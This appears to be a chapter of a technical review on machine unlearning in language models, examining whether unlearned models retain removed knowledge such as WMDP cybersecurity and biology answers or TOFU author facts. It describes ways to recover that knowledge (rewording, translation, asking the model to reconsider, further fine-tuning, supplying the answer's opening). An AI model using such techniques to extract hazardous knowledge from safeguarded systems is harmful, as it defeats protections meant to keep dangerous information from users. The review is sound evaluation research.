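Tests of hazardous knowledge mostly use multiple choice, and a model can do badly on them even when another measure still picks out the correct answers. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a study by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They tested 23 publicly available unlearned models on the 1,987 questions in WMDP's cybersecurity part. On the standard test, accuracy had fallen towards the level of guessing. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each option. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct text still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

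In those models, the standard multiple-choice score had fallen much further than accuracy at ranking the answers themselves. One plausible reason is that developers choose their settings by the standard score. The models may still have forgotten a good deal, since "most" could mean anything from just over half the questions to nearly all of them, and ranking at random would get a quarter right.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), an older study, shows how much the guessing level matters in such comparisons. Doshi and Stickland unlearned biology and cybersecurity from two open chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, using RMU and their version of LLMU, which is gradient ascent with a KL retain term. They used WMDP's documents as one forget set and a large collection of Wikipedia articles on biology as another. They stopped unlearning once a model scored below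 20% on the relevant multiple-choice questions.

They then presented the same questions in about forty other ways. In 17 of these, five solved questions on another subject came first. The rest added filler text, turned the question into a poem or a conversation, replaced technical terms with common words, or translated the question and its options into one of eleven languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama. The last column gives the best result from any of these variants.

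| Method and subject | Original model | After unlearning | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, Wikipedia biology | 69.6 | 11.7 | 39.6 |
| RMU, Wikipedia biology | 69.6 | 13.6 | 37.6 |
| LLMU, WMDP biology | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 |
| RMU, WMDP biology | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 |
| LLMU, WMDP cybersecurity | 46.6 | 1.0 | 17.8 |
| RMU, WMDP cybersecurity | 46.6 | 6.0 | 16.4 |

Doshi and Stickland emphasize increases of more than tenfold. The largest, which they put at 1,750%, is from 1.0% to 17.8% after translation into Farsi, still below the 25% expected from blind guessing. A model can score 1% only if it mostly fails to choose an option, so a variant that gets it to choose again will raise the score even if the model knows nothing. Across both models, only three of the twelve best variants reached 30%, and picking the best of forty attempts favours lucky results.

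The three higher scores suggest that knowledge remained. After unlearning with LLMU, Llama scored 37.4% on WMDP biology questions translated into Hindi, which is (37.4 − 25) / (71.0 − 25) = 27% of the original model's lead over guessing. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions where the model chose an option. The same model scored 59% on this measure without rewording, but it chose an option on only about one question in twenty, and those may have been easy ones. RMU left much less knowledge, with a score of 30% on the same measure.

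Doshi and Stickland found more persuasive evidence when they trained the unlearned models on ordinary web text with no particular connection to the forgotten subjects. For both unlearning methods, Llama's accuracy on biology returned to about 70%, matching the original model's. The models are unlikely to have relearned the answers from such text, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

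### A second chance to answer

A user can question a model's answer without rewording the question. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tried this with the same two models on WMDP. After the model answered a multiple-choice question, the user either asked it to reconsider or, if the answer was wrong, told it so. In one version, the software also removed the wrong option, leaving the model three to choose from.

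The table gives the percentage of biology questions Llama answered correctly. The last column covers only the questions it first got wrong, which it answered again after the software removed its wrong choice. Guessing would give 25% in the first two columns and 33% in the last.

| Method | First answer | After a request to reconsider | Second attempt at missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67 | 66 | 49 |
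| Gradient ascent | 25 | 41 | 68 |
| NPO | 25 | 48 | 60 |
| RMU | 27 | 27 | 37 |

Asking a model to reconsider gives it no information about the right answer, and doing so slightly lowered the original model's score. Yet it restored about 40% of the original model's advantage over random guessing after unlearning with gradient ascent, and 56% after NPO. The effect was much weaker on Zephyr, where the score rose only from 25% to 29% after plain gradient ascent and hardly changed after plain NPO.

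The unlearned models score higher than the original in the last column because they missed easier questions. The original model mostly missed questions it couldn't answer, while the unlearned models also missed many that the original would have got right. With one wrong option removed, the gradient ascent model's second answers were about as accurate as the original model's first answers.

Three of the first-round unlearned models, trained with different methods or from different originals, have exactly the same accuracy of 24.90%. That would happen if they all answered every question with the same letter. In that case, the problem was that training had largely disabled the choice between letters rather than the knowledge behind it. Pan and Wang don't report how often the models chose each letter, so this is only a guess.

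RMU withstood the test better, but partly because the model had become unresponsive. After RMU, Llama changed its answer in only 18% of cases when told it was wrong, while the original model almost always did. When Pan and Wang raised the learning rate for gradient ascent and NPO, recovery fell for those methods too, and the models again nearly stopped changing their answers. A model may keep repeating a wrong letter even if it retains the knowledge, so low recovery doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

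Earlier conversation can improve a model's answers on the forgotten subject, even when that conversation is unrelated to it. Pan and Wang had the models answer a series of other questions first and gave them the correct answer after each mistake. Many models trained with gradient ascent or NPO then did better on the final WMDP question. For Llama, this happened even after open-ended questions on an unrelated subject. Zephyr recovered mainly when the earlier questions were also multiple choice, which suggests that practice with the format restored its ability to use it.

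### Naming a face and confirming a name

Models that accept images and text can be tested both on naming a person and on confirming a name they are given. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to stop recognizing three people, including the football manager Alex Ferguson, while still recognizing seven others. They showed it photographs with three prompts. One asked for the person's name, another told the model to identify the person, and the last asked whether the person was, for example, Alex Ferguson.

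The table shows how often, in percent, the model gave the right name or said yes. It includes six of the thirteen methods. Of those not yet described, HFRU changes only the part of the model that processes images, RAZOR edits selected components of that part, and MMUnlearner changes parameters chosen for their link to the people to be forgotten.

| Method | Names person to forget | Same, reworded prompt | Confirms person to forget | Names person to keep | Confirms person to keep |
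|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77 | 83 | 98 | 81 | 99 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| SimNPO | 0 | 0 | 85 | 1 | 47 |
| UNDIAL | 0 | 0 | 64 | 3 | 83 |
| RAZOR | 6 | 7 | 93 | 40 | 95 |
| MMUnlearner | 0 | 0 | 41 | 87 | 99 |
| HFRU | 0 | 0 | 4 | 99 | 99 |

Forgetting carried over well to the reworded prompt, but this was the only rewording and it was very similar to the original. Forgetting often failed to carry over to the yes-or-no question. Lin and colleagues conclude that several methods suppress the name while leaving the visual association partly intact.

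The yes-or-no test can't show for every method that the model still recognizes people, because the correct answer is always yes. No question pairs a photograph of one person with another person's name, so a model that says yes to everything would appear to remember everyone. After unlearning with UNDIAL, for instance, a model could name only 3% of the people it was meant to remember but confirmed 83% of them. It may have recognized them, or it may just tend to answer yes.

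The MMUnlearner model confirmed 41% of the people to forget and 99% of those to keep, so it wasn't just answering yes to everything. The same model never gave the forgotten names when asked for them, so forgetting carried over only partly to the new format. HFRU did well on every prompt and still recognized the people to keep. NPO also got a perfect score for forgetting, but only because the model had stopped recognizing anyone.

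### Questions in other languages

Results on translated questions seem to conflict. In Doshi and Stickland's experiments, translation was the most effective variant in five of the twelve cases, and questions in Hindi, Bengali, Telugu and Farsi got more correct answers than the original English question. A more recent study found very little leakage in other languages.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, found that strategic questioning in English could still recover much of the information that unlearned models appeared to have forgotten on standard tests. The researchers also translated the 40 questions of TOFU's smallest forget set into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. They asked the translated questions, without any special prompting, of versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct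 unlearned with NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO. Only 33 of 1,116 replies, or 3%, passed their threshold for a leak.

That figure would suggest that forgetting carries over to other languages if the original model had answered the translated questions well, but Gupta and colleagues give no score for the original model in any of the seven languages. The model had learned about the invented authors from English questions and answers and may never have been able to produce those facts in Japanese. If it couldn't, a leak rate of zero would not show whether unlearning had worked.

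The scoring may also have missed leaks in some languages. A reply counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L score, which measures shared words, was above 0.3. The paper describes how the team translated the questions and checked the translations, but doesn't mention translating the answers. If the software compared each reply with the English answer, a correct reply in Arabic or Hindi script would share almost no words with it. A German reply would share at least the names, which might be enough to score above 0.3.

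Models trained with each of the four unlearning methods leaked on 10% of the German questions, 5% of the Spanish ones, and none of those in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. Because the methods work so differently, these identical rates probably don't depend mainly on unlearning. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the threshold against human judgments.

Doshi and Stickland use multiple-choice questions, which avoid the problem of script because the correct answer is a letter in every language. But they don't report the original model's scores on the translations either, so we can't tell from their results how much of its knowledge in Hindi survived unlearning.

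## Why does forgetting stay close to the listed wording?

Training makes an answer less likely after a listed question. How much of this change carries over to a reworded question depends on how similarly the two questions use the model's parameters. A short formula gives the amount for a single small training step.

### Similar and dissimilar gradients

Let z be the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)). Let g be its gradient, which records for every parameter how much z would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Write g_L for the listed question and g_R for the reworded one. A step of gradient ascent on the listed question moves the parameters by −s × g_L, where s is a small positive number. To a first approximation, the log-odds change by

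listed question: −s × (g_L · g_L)

reworded question: −s × (g_L · g_R)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the products. Dividing the second line by the first gives the share of the change that reaches the reworded question:

share = (g_L · g_R) / (g_L · g_L)

If the two gradients have the same length, the share is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A negative share would mean that suppressing the answer under one wording makes it more likely under the other.

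An invented example shows how this affects probabilities. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the correct one starts at 90% under every wording (a log-odds of 2.2). If training lowers the log-odds by 5 on the listed question, the correct answer's probability there drops to 5.7%. A paraphrase that receives 0.8 of the change ends at 14%, and one that receives half of it ends at 42%. The table also includes a smaller and a larger reduction in log-odds.

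| Wording | Fall of 2 | Fall of 5 | Fall of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 55% | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| Reworded, share 0.8 | 65% | 14% | 0.3% |
| Reworded, share 0.5 | 77% | 42% | 5.7% |
| Reworded, share 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With a fall of 10, even the paraphrase that receives half the change drops to 5.7%. This matches the results of Choi and colleagues, whose strongest methods suppressed the reworded answers almost as thoroughly as the listed ones. NPO's weight shrinks as the listed answer becomes less likely, so it may stop lowering probabilities before a paraphrase that receives a small share of the change has fallen far.

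The formula is exact only for very small steps. Real training takes many steps, the gradients change along the way, and AdamW rescales each parameter separately, so the share won't stay fixed. The account explains how forgetting could stay close to the list, but the share for real paraphrases has to be measured.

### How a retain term can narrow forgetting

Training on a retain set also updates the model's parameters. Questions about other people's birth years probably use many of the same parameters as the question about Stephen King's, so training the model to keep those answers can also partly restore "1947".

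Suppose, in the invented example, that retain training raises the log-odds by 2 on both the listed and the reworded question. To bring the listed answer down to 5.7% again, the forget term must push by 7 instead of 5. A paraphrase with a share of 0.8 receives 5.6 of that push, and the retain term cancels 2 of it. The net fall is 3.6, so the paraphrase ends at 20% instead of 14%. With a share of 0.5, the net fall is only 1.5, and the paraphrase ends at 67% instead of 42%. The retain term raises both wordings equally, but the extra forget push fully offsets that rise only on the listed one.

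Some results in UGBench fit this. On the 1% split of TOFU, the ordinary retain term undid nearly all of gradient ascent's effect on reworded questions, and Wang and colleagues got almost the same result with the KL term. But for NPO, neither retain term made any real difference.

This is weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each method and don't report scores on the listed questions of that split. The retain terms may have weakened forgetting under every wording, as happened on the 5% split, where both scores are available. There, adding the KL term to gradient ascent raised the answer probability from 83% to 90% on the listed questions and from 60% to 64% on the reworded ones.

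### Does the fact survive in the middle layers?

Wang and colleagues propose two causes for poor transfer to paraphrases. The first is that the unlearned model still retrieves the fact in its middle layers. They looked at the next-token predictions at each layer, as if the calculation had stopped there, and tracked the rank of the first important token of the correct answer. After gradient ascent, that token rose quickly through the ranking in the middle layers, though the exact layer varied with the kind of fact.

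But the token also ranked high in the final layers, which determine what the model writes. The model had hardly forgotten the fact, which fits the 83% answer probability on the listed questions, so this isn't a case of a fact surviving only in the middle layers. A stronger demonstration of hidden knowledge would use a model that no longer gives the answer and compare its layers with those of the retrained reference.

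The evidence is also only correlational. Wang and colleagues observed the middle layers but did not remove the fact from them to test whether the model would then fail on paraphrases. They report that the correct token ranked lower at every layer after unlearning with their method, PERMU. This method trains the model towards the predictions it makes when random noise obscures the person's name. PERMU also caused more forgetting, with an answer probability of 39% on the listed questions, so the lower ranks may be another sign of stronger forgetting.

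Even if the fact survives in the middle layers, that doesn't fully explain why the model forgets it only for the listed wording. The listed question and the paraphrase pass through the same layers. If the model retrieves "1947" for both of them there, some later part of the calculation must block it for the listed question and let it through for the paraphrase.

### Do other wordings of the answer survive?

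The second proposed cause is that training suppresses only one wording of the answer. Wang and colleagues tested this with LLaMA2-7B on the 1% split by measuring the probability of a reworded answer after both versions of the question. The table gives the averages in percent.

| Method | Reworded answer, listed question | Reworded answer, reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 17.48 | 17.91 |
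| Task vectors | 13.51 | 14.66 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 11.46 | 12.60 |
| ULD | 9.89 | 10.31 |
| PERMU | 9.06 | 9.34 |

Rewording the question as well adds only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues take the probabilities themselves as a sign that the models still recall the answers. Whether they are right depends on what the original model and the retrained reference would have scored, and the table includes neither.

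Two other results suggest that a score between 9% and 18% could come from a model that has forgotten everything or from one that has forgotten nothing. On the 5% split, the retrained reference gave the listed answers a probability of 15% without having learned them. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) also trained Llama2-7B on TOFU, using one wording per fact. Before any unlearning, their model gave new wordings of the questions and answers an average probability of only 12%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different paraphrases.

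### Does suppression attach to sentence structure?

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that unlearning mainly suppresses the sentence patterns in the list and leaves much of the specific information intact. Most of their evidence comes from relearning. When someone trains an unlearned model further on harmless text that doesn't contain the forgotten answers, the model sometimes starts giving those answers again. Earlier work attributed this to the harmless text sharing a topic with the forgotten material.

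Yoon and colleagues tested a chat version of Llama-2-7B on the 5% split of TOFU, using questions that give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name. After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or a third method, SCRUB, they trained the model further on one of two sets of questions. The first set had questions about other facts, such as genre, for the forgotten authors. The second had questions in the same form as the test questions, but about authors the model was meant to remember.

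The second set brought back far more names with all three methods. In one comparison, the model recovered 20% of the names after 11 steps of training on the same-form questions and 80% after 23 steps, but none after up to 47 steps on the questions about the forgotten authors themselves. When Yoon and colleagues gave the same training to a model that had never learned about those authors, it produced none of the names, so the names must have survived unlearning.

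But the two sets differ in more than sentence structure. The same-form questions also give the same kind of clue and require the same kind of answer, so they may have restored the general ability to name an author from a birthplace and a date.

To explain the difference, Yoon and colleagues compared gradients in the unlearned models. The average gradient of the test questions was much closer in direction to that of the same-form questions than to that of the questions about the same authors. If form matters this much, a paraphrase with a new sentence structure might receive only a small share of the change. But the comparison used questions about different facts, so it doesn't measure how much of the change carries over from a question to its own paraphrase.

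This comparison is also correlational, and Yoon and colleagues made it after unlearning. By then, training had made the answers' usual opening very unlikely, so the gradient of any answer with that opening would tend to restore the same words. Some of the similarity may therefore be a result of unlearning rather than a reason why it failed.

### Forgetting how to begin the answer

The openings matter because many TOFU answers repeat the question before giving the name. For example, the answer about the author born in Kuwait City first restates his place and date of birth, then ends with "is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the whole sentence, which it can do by making any of the words less likely. The opening words recur across the list, so their updates reinforce one another, while each name belongs to only one author. Yoon and colleagues found that the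 loss rose more on these openings than on the names during unlearning.

To see how much this mattered, they then added the beginning of the answer, up to and including "is", after the question and let the model continue. The model completed about 90% of the answers with the correct name, which it had been trained to forget, and at every stage of unlearning it did better than with the question alone.

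This is causal evidence, because only the supplied opening changed while the model and the question stayed the same. Much of the apparent forgetting was an inability to begin the usual answer. The experiment doesn't directly explain why paraphrases can still elicit the name, since it used only the original questions. The reason is probably that a reworded question leads the model to open its reply differently. If training hasn't suppressed that opening, the model can use it and go on to give the name.

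The suppression of openings should matter less when an answer is little more than the fact. If the listed answer to the question about King is just "1947", there are no surrounding words for training to suppress instead of the fact. TOFU's long answers may therefore exaggerate the effect.

### How far the structure explanation extends

Yoon and colleagues repeated the relearning experiment with facts that a model had learned in pretraining. They unlearned a collection of fan chat and trivia questions about Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B and used ten of the trivia questions as the test. They then trained the model on similar questions about *The Lord of the Rings*, *Star Wars* and other stories. This improved its answers much more than training on passages about Harry Potter did, although the passages directly or partially answered five of the ten test questions. But a judge scored how well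 the model answered, and this was the base version of Llama, which is not trained to hold conversations. Practice with trivia questions could therefore raise the score by making the model better at answering questions in general, and some scores did end up higher than before unlearning.

Another test used a review article about ACE, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure. Yoon and colleagues used gradient ascent to make the model unlearn the article, then trained it on one of two nonsense texts. One followed the article's sentences, with "caravans" and "stalactites" in place of scientific terms, and the other followed the form of the five test questions. The first text restored the answers almost completely after about 24 steps, and the second restored them much less. They attribute this difference to the first text's structural similarity to the article. However, the first text still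 contained the names of ACE and two of its variants, while the second contained none of these names, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of structure from that of topic.

The similarity measure is also a problem. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another and converts the count to a score between 0 and 1. On TOFU, the same-form questions scored 0.45 and the questions about the same authors scored 0.23. In an experiment with a larger set of Harry Potter questions, though, *Lorem ipsum* placeholder text and a text about wizards and magic both scored 0.18, and passages about Harry scored 0.19. Differences that small are weak evidence of differences in sentence structure. Yoon and colleagues did confirm the contrast between their two TOFU sets with two grammar-based measures.

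In the *Lorem ipsum* experiment, the Latin text restored the forgotten answers about as well as the passages about Harry did when the model was trained on each text for the same number of steps. Neither a shared topic nor a shared English sentence pattern can explain that recovery. Some of it may come from further training of almost any kind undoing general damage.

### Rewording the list

If most of the training goes into repeated sentence patterns, a list with more varied patterns should work better. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the name questions in different forms and discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar. In one new version, the question is who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date and became a known author. In the examples they print, the answers keep their original wording.

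With the original list, the forgotten names came back during further training on same-form questions, even after many steps of gradient ascent, but with the reworded list, none came back once unlearning had run for 50 steps. Supplying the opening of the answer also stopped recovering the names. The model completed 30% of them after 25 steps of unlearning and none at later stages, the same as when it had only the question. Since the change to the list was deliberate, this is causal evidence that the list's wording affects what the model forgets.

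The remedy also reduced the damage. On retained questions, the model's ROUGE score was 0.10 after training on the original list and 0.41 after training on the reworded one. Both models were still badly damaged. The length-corrected probability of a correct retained answer was 0.4% with the original list and 6% with the reworded one. Further training may therefore have brought back some of the names in the original-list model by repairing its general ability to answer such questions.

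The main test measured whether names returned after further training, not whether forgetting carries over to paraphrases. But if the model was trained only on the new versions of the questions, its failure on the original questions is an example of forgetting that reached an unlisted wording. The next chapter covers whether adding paraphrases to the list makes forgetting carry over.

### Does it matter how the model learned the fact?

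Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri kept the facts the same and varied the texts from which models learned them. They used TOFU and an expanded version of the invented families from the study of deep unlearning. They fine-tuned models on either one description of each fact or three paraphrases. They then unlearned some of the facts with gradient ascent or task vectors, using descriptions the models had not seen. They tested the models on another set of new descriptions, so forgetting counted only if it carried over to wordings outside the list.

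Their score measures the trade-off between forgetting and retention as unlearning gets stronger. They divide the model's knowledge of the target facts and its knowledge of the other facts by their respective starting values, plot one against the other, and take the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means both kinds of knowledge disappear at the same rate, and a higher score means the target facts disappear faster. The table gives the results for gradient ascent with one description of each fact on the list.

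| Facts with three paraphrases in training | Llama2-7B, families | Gemma2-2B, families | Llama2-7B, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Only the facts to forget | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Only the facts to keep | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| All facts | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

An earlier version of the study, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), reports that learning from paraphrases improves unlearning, while the later version finds that paraphrasing the facts to forget makes unlearning harder. The findings are compatible because the earlier version compared only the first and last rows of the table, and paraphrasing everything did at least as well as paraphrasing nothing in 44 of 48 comparisons. The later version adds the two middle rows. Paraphrases make whichever facts they cover harder to remove, and when they cover everything, the benefit to the facts the model should keep slightly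 outweighs the added difficulty of removing the others.

Because Wu and colleagues controlled the training texts, these results are causal, but the cause may be repetition rather than varied wording. The models trained for the same number of epochs in each condition, so a fact with three paraphrases appeared three times as often as a fact with one. Repeating a single description three times might have had a similar effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases lead a model to structure its knowledge better, but they leave the mechanism to later work.

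Llama2-7B's knowledge of the families was already tied to the wording before unlearning. For these facts, Wu and colleagues measured only the probability of the last key word in a sentence. After learning from a single description, the model gave that word a probability of 95% in the training sentence but only 47% in a new one. With three paraphrases, the figures were 92% and 68%. A low score on a paraphrase after unlearning can therefore reflect narrow learning as well as broad forgetting.

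### Facts that share a paragraph

Real texts usually state several facts together. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained models on paragraphs that each covered everything about one person, in three versions. In one, they tried to remove scattered facts and keep the rest of each paragraph. In another, they removed everything about ten people. The third used paragraphs that give each fact its own sentence. The table uses the invented families and again one new description per fact.

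| Training text and facts to forget | Llama2-7B, gradient ascent | Llama2-7B, task vectors | Gemma2-2B, gradient ascent | Gemma2-2B, task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts, some to forget | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Interwoven paragraphs, some facts to forget | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Interwoven paragraphs, whole people to forget | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| One fact per sentence, some facts to forget | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

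With interwoven paragraphs, the models lost the other facts about as fast as the target facts. Forgetting can therefore miss a paraphrase of the target fact while damaging a neighbouring fact. The gradient account allows for both, since two wordings of one fact may depend on partly different parameters, and two facts learned from the same sentence may depend on similar ones. Wu and colleagues didn't measure gradients, so this connection is a conjecture, but the effect of the paragraph layout is causal.

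All of this concerns facts that models learned in fine-tuning. This study did not test whether the same holds for pretraining, where a well-known fact appears in many more wordings and contexts.

### Does transfer depend on the task?

Results differ considerably between datasets. Some kinds of knowledge may be easier to forget broadly, but Wu and colleagues argue that the layout of the training data can produce such differences. In the earlier version, models trained on paragraphs scored 0.58 to 0.60 on TOFU but mostly close to 0.5 on the families. However, the TOFU task removed whole authors, while the families task removed scattered facts. When the team removed whole people from the families too, the scores rose in all 18 comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.13.

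The later version made the opposite change and removed scattered facts from TOFU. With task vectors, the score fell from 0.59 to about 0.50, so most of TOFU's advantage disappeared. With gradient ascent, it fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, still well above the scores for the families, so the layout of the facts doesn't fully explain TOFU's advantage. TOFU also uses questions and answers instead of plain sentences, and Wu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on its paragraphs at a third of the learning rate.

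The way a model learned its facts might also help explain the Harry Potter results in UGBench, where the partial forgetting carried over almost completely to reworded questions. Llama's pretraining data probably stated those facts in many wordings, whereas the model learned each TOFU fact from one question and answer. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the Harry Potter questions before unlearning, and the answers are much shorter than TOFU's. An experiment to isolate the effect of the task would need the same facts, learned from the same texts, in tasks that differ only in what the model has to do.

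## Can a better list solve the problem?

Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the questions on a list kept further training from bringing the forgotten names back. Adding paraphrases to the list is therefore an obvious remedy, and Singh and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with their 100 questions about historical events. In some runs they trained on one wording of each question for 60 epochs, and in others they added five paraphrases of each question and trained for 10 epochs, so each fact came up 60 times either way.

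### Paraphrases or repetition

The table compares the two kinds of list. "Recalled" is the worst-case score, the percentage of facts that the model revealed under at least one test wording. "Retained" is the average accuracy on held-out questions about related events. The win rate comes from a judge that compared the model's replies to general instructions with the original model's, and 0.5 means they were equally good. JensUn, Singh and colleagues' own method, uses a bounded loss to train the model to answer "No idea". The first updates from this loss are small, which is meant to limit damage early in training.

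| Method | Recalled, one wording | Recalled, paraphrases | Retained, one wording | Retained, paraphrases | Win rate, one wording | Win rate, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 76 | 60 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 2 | 49 | 47 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| NPO | 3 | 6 | 14 | 45 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| RMU | 19 | 12 | 59 | 59 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
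| SimNPO | 29 | 32 | 45 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 50 | 56 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that longer training and more paraphrases work about equally well. With 100 questions, each percentage point in the "recalled" columns is one fact, so most differences there are two or three facts. RMU is the only method that forgot more with paraphrases, and its gain may have another cause. Its scores for recall, general knowledge and win rate in the paraphrase run are identical to those Singh and colleagues report in a separate comparison for a run without paraphrases at a learning rate 3.5 times higher. With paraphrases, RMU's general knowledge score on MMLU also fell from 57% to 50%, while the other methods' MMLU scores changed by less than one point.

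Adding paraphrases mainly helped retention. NPO kept 45% of the related facts with paraphrases and 14% without them. But Singh and colleagues also paraphrased the retain questions, and those extra wordings may explain the improvement.

The comparison favours repetition because four of the six methods had already reduced recall to 3% or less with one wording, which left paraphrases almost nothing to improve. Paraphrases might help more when training is shorter or gentler. NPO weights each listed question separately, so a listed paraphrase should keep its full effect until the model has suppressed the answer to that paraphrase too. Testing this would require stopping training while the model still answers unlisted paraphrases and comparing the two lists at that point.

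The test paraphrases were also not fully independent of the training ones. Phi-4-mini wrote the training versions, while Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini wrote the test versions. All four models received the same instructions, and the two Phi models come from the same Microsoft family. Different models may also have produced nearly the same sentence, because a question like who was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials has a limited number of natural phrasings. Such overlap would have helped the runs with paraphrases, but they still did no better at forgetting.

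Unlearning for sixty epochs on one wording even suppressed the facts in other question formats. Singh and colleagues gave the single-wording models fill-in-the-blank questions and questions that gave the first letters of the answer as a hint. These revealed one more fact after NPO and none after the other methods. This fits the earlier finding of Choi and colleagues that very strong suppression tends to carry over, and it has a similar drawback. Apart from JensUn, every method that reduced recall to 3% or less had a win rate of 0.21 or lower.

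### Adding other kinds of question

A list can also include questions about a fact from another direction. The SUITE dataset, from *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026), does this for 25 facts in each of four topics. Each fact has a direct question, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, and a reversed one, such as which space shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. Each question comes in ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions, which makes 30 entries per fact and 750 per topic.

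The test also includes indirect questions, which never appear on the list. One asks how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred, so the model has to identify the disaster. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training versions and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test versions, which separates the two sets more clearly than using related models would.

Peleg and colleagues then compared this list with a narrower one, adapted from Singh and colleagues' questions. They used each list to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the Challenger disaster. The table shows the percentage of facts that the model revealed in response to at least one direct or indirect question, and to at least one reversed question. The last two columns show its average accuracy on what it should retain.

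| Method | Direct or indirect, narrow list | Direct or indirect, SUITE | Reversed, narrow list | Reversed, SUITE | Retained, narrow list | Retained, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 28 | 12 | 92 | 0 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 24 | 20 | 92 | 24 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 80 | 68 | 100 | 96 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
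| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |

The largest gains are on reversed questions, where NPO went from revealing 92% of the facts to none. SUITE's list contains reversed questions, so this shows that a list works for the forms it includes, not that the effect transfers to new forms. The indirect questions provide evidence of transfer, but they cover 25 facts, so each fact counts for four percentage points. NPO's improvement from 28% to 12% is a difference of four facts, and PDU's from 24% to 20% is a difference of one. Some of the improvement may also come from better coverage of the facts, because Peleg and colleagues wrote SUITE's questions from scratch and the narrow list may not include every fact they tested.

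A broad list can do little with an unsuitable method, such as RMU. After RMU training on SUITE, the model revealed only 8% of the facts under direct questions, but 68% when the test also included indirect ones. The indirect questions leave out the topic's name, so the model may have learned to respond mainly to that name.

SUITE also has a broader retain set, which probably explains why GradDiff retained almost twice as much. The retain set includes questions about the shuttle's earlier flights, other disasters, and unrelated things that share a word with the topic. One question is which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger". The original model correctly answered "L", but the models trained on the narrow list with GradDiff, NPO, PDU, RMU and JensUn all got it wrong. Since Peleg and colleagues changed both sets at once, their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

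### Leaving examples out

Adding examples can increase the damage to other knowledge, so *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) shortens the list by dropping the examples its authors expect to do the most harm. They had noticed that a model lost more of its usefulness when its activations varied more across the listed questions. Across topics, this variation had a correlation of −0.71 with the usefulness that remained.

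Their method, UPCORE, takes the activations at the last token of each question, from the model's next-to-last layer. An algorithm called an isolation forest then repeatedly divides the questions at random, by picking one of the activation values and a cut-off, until each question is alone. An unusual question usually ends up alone after a few cuts. Its score is

score = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts it took to isolate the question, and c is the number expected for a list of that length. For a list of 400 questions, c is about 11. A question that takes 11 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes only six scores 0.69. UPCORE drops the 10% of questions with the highest scores and applies an ordinary unlearning method to the rest.

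Patil and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with short factual prompts such as "Kyoto University is located in the country of", grouped into topics. The table compares the complete list, a random 90% of it and UPCORE's selection after ten epochs of gradient ascent with a retain set. All scores except usefulness are ROUGE scores.

| List | Facts to forget | Neighbouring facts | Retain set | Usefulness |
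|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.546 | 0.433 |
| Complete | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.381 | 0.182 |
| Random 90% | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.411 | 0.211 |
| UPCORE | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.430 | 0.350 |

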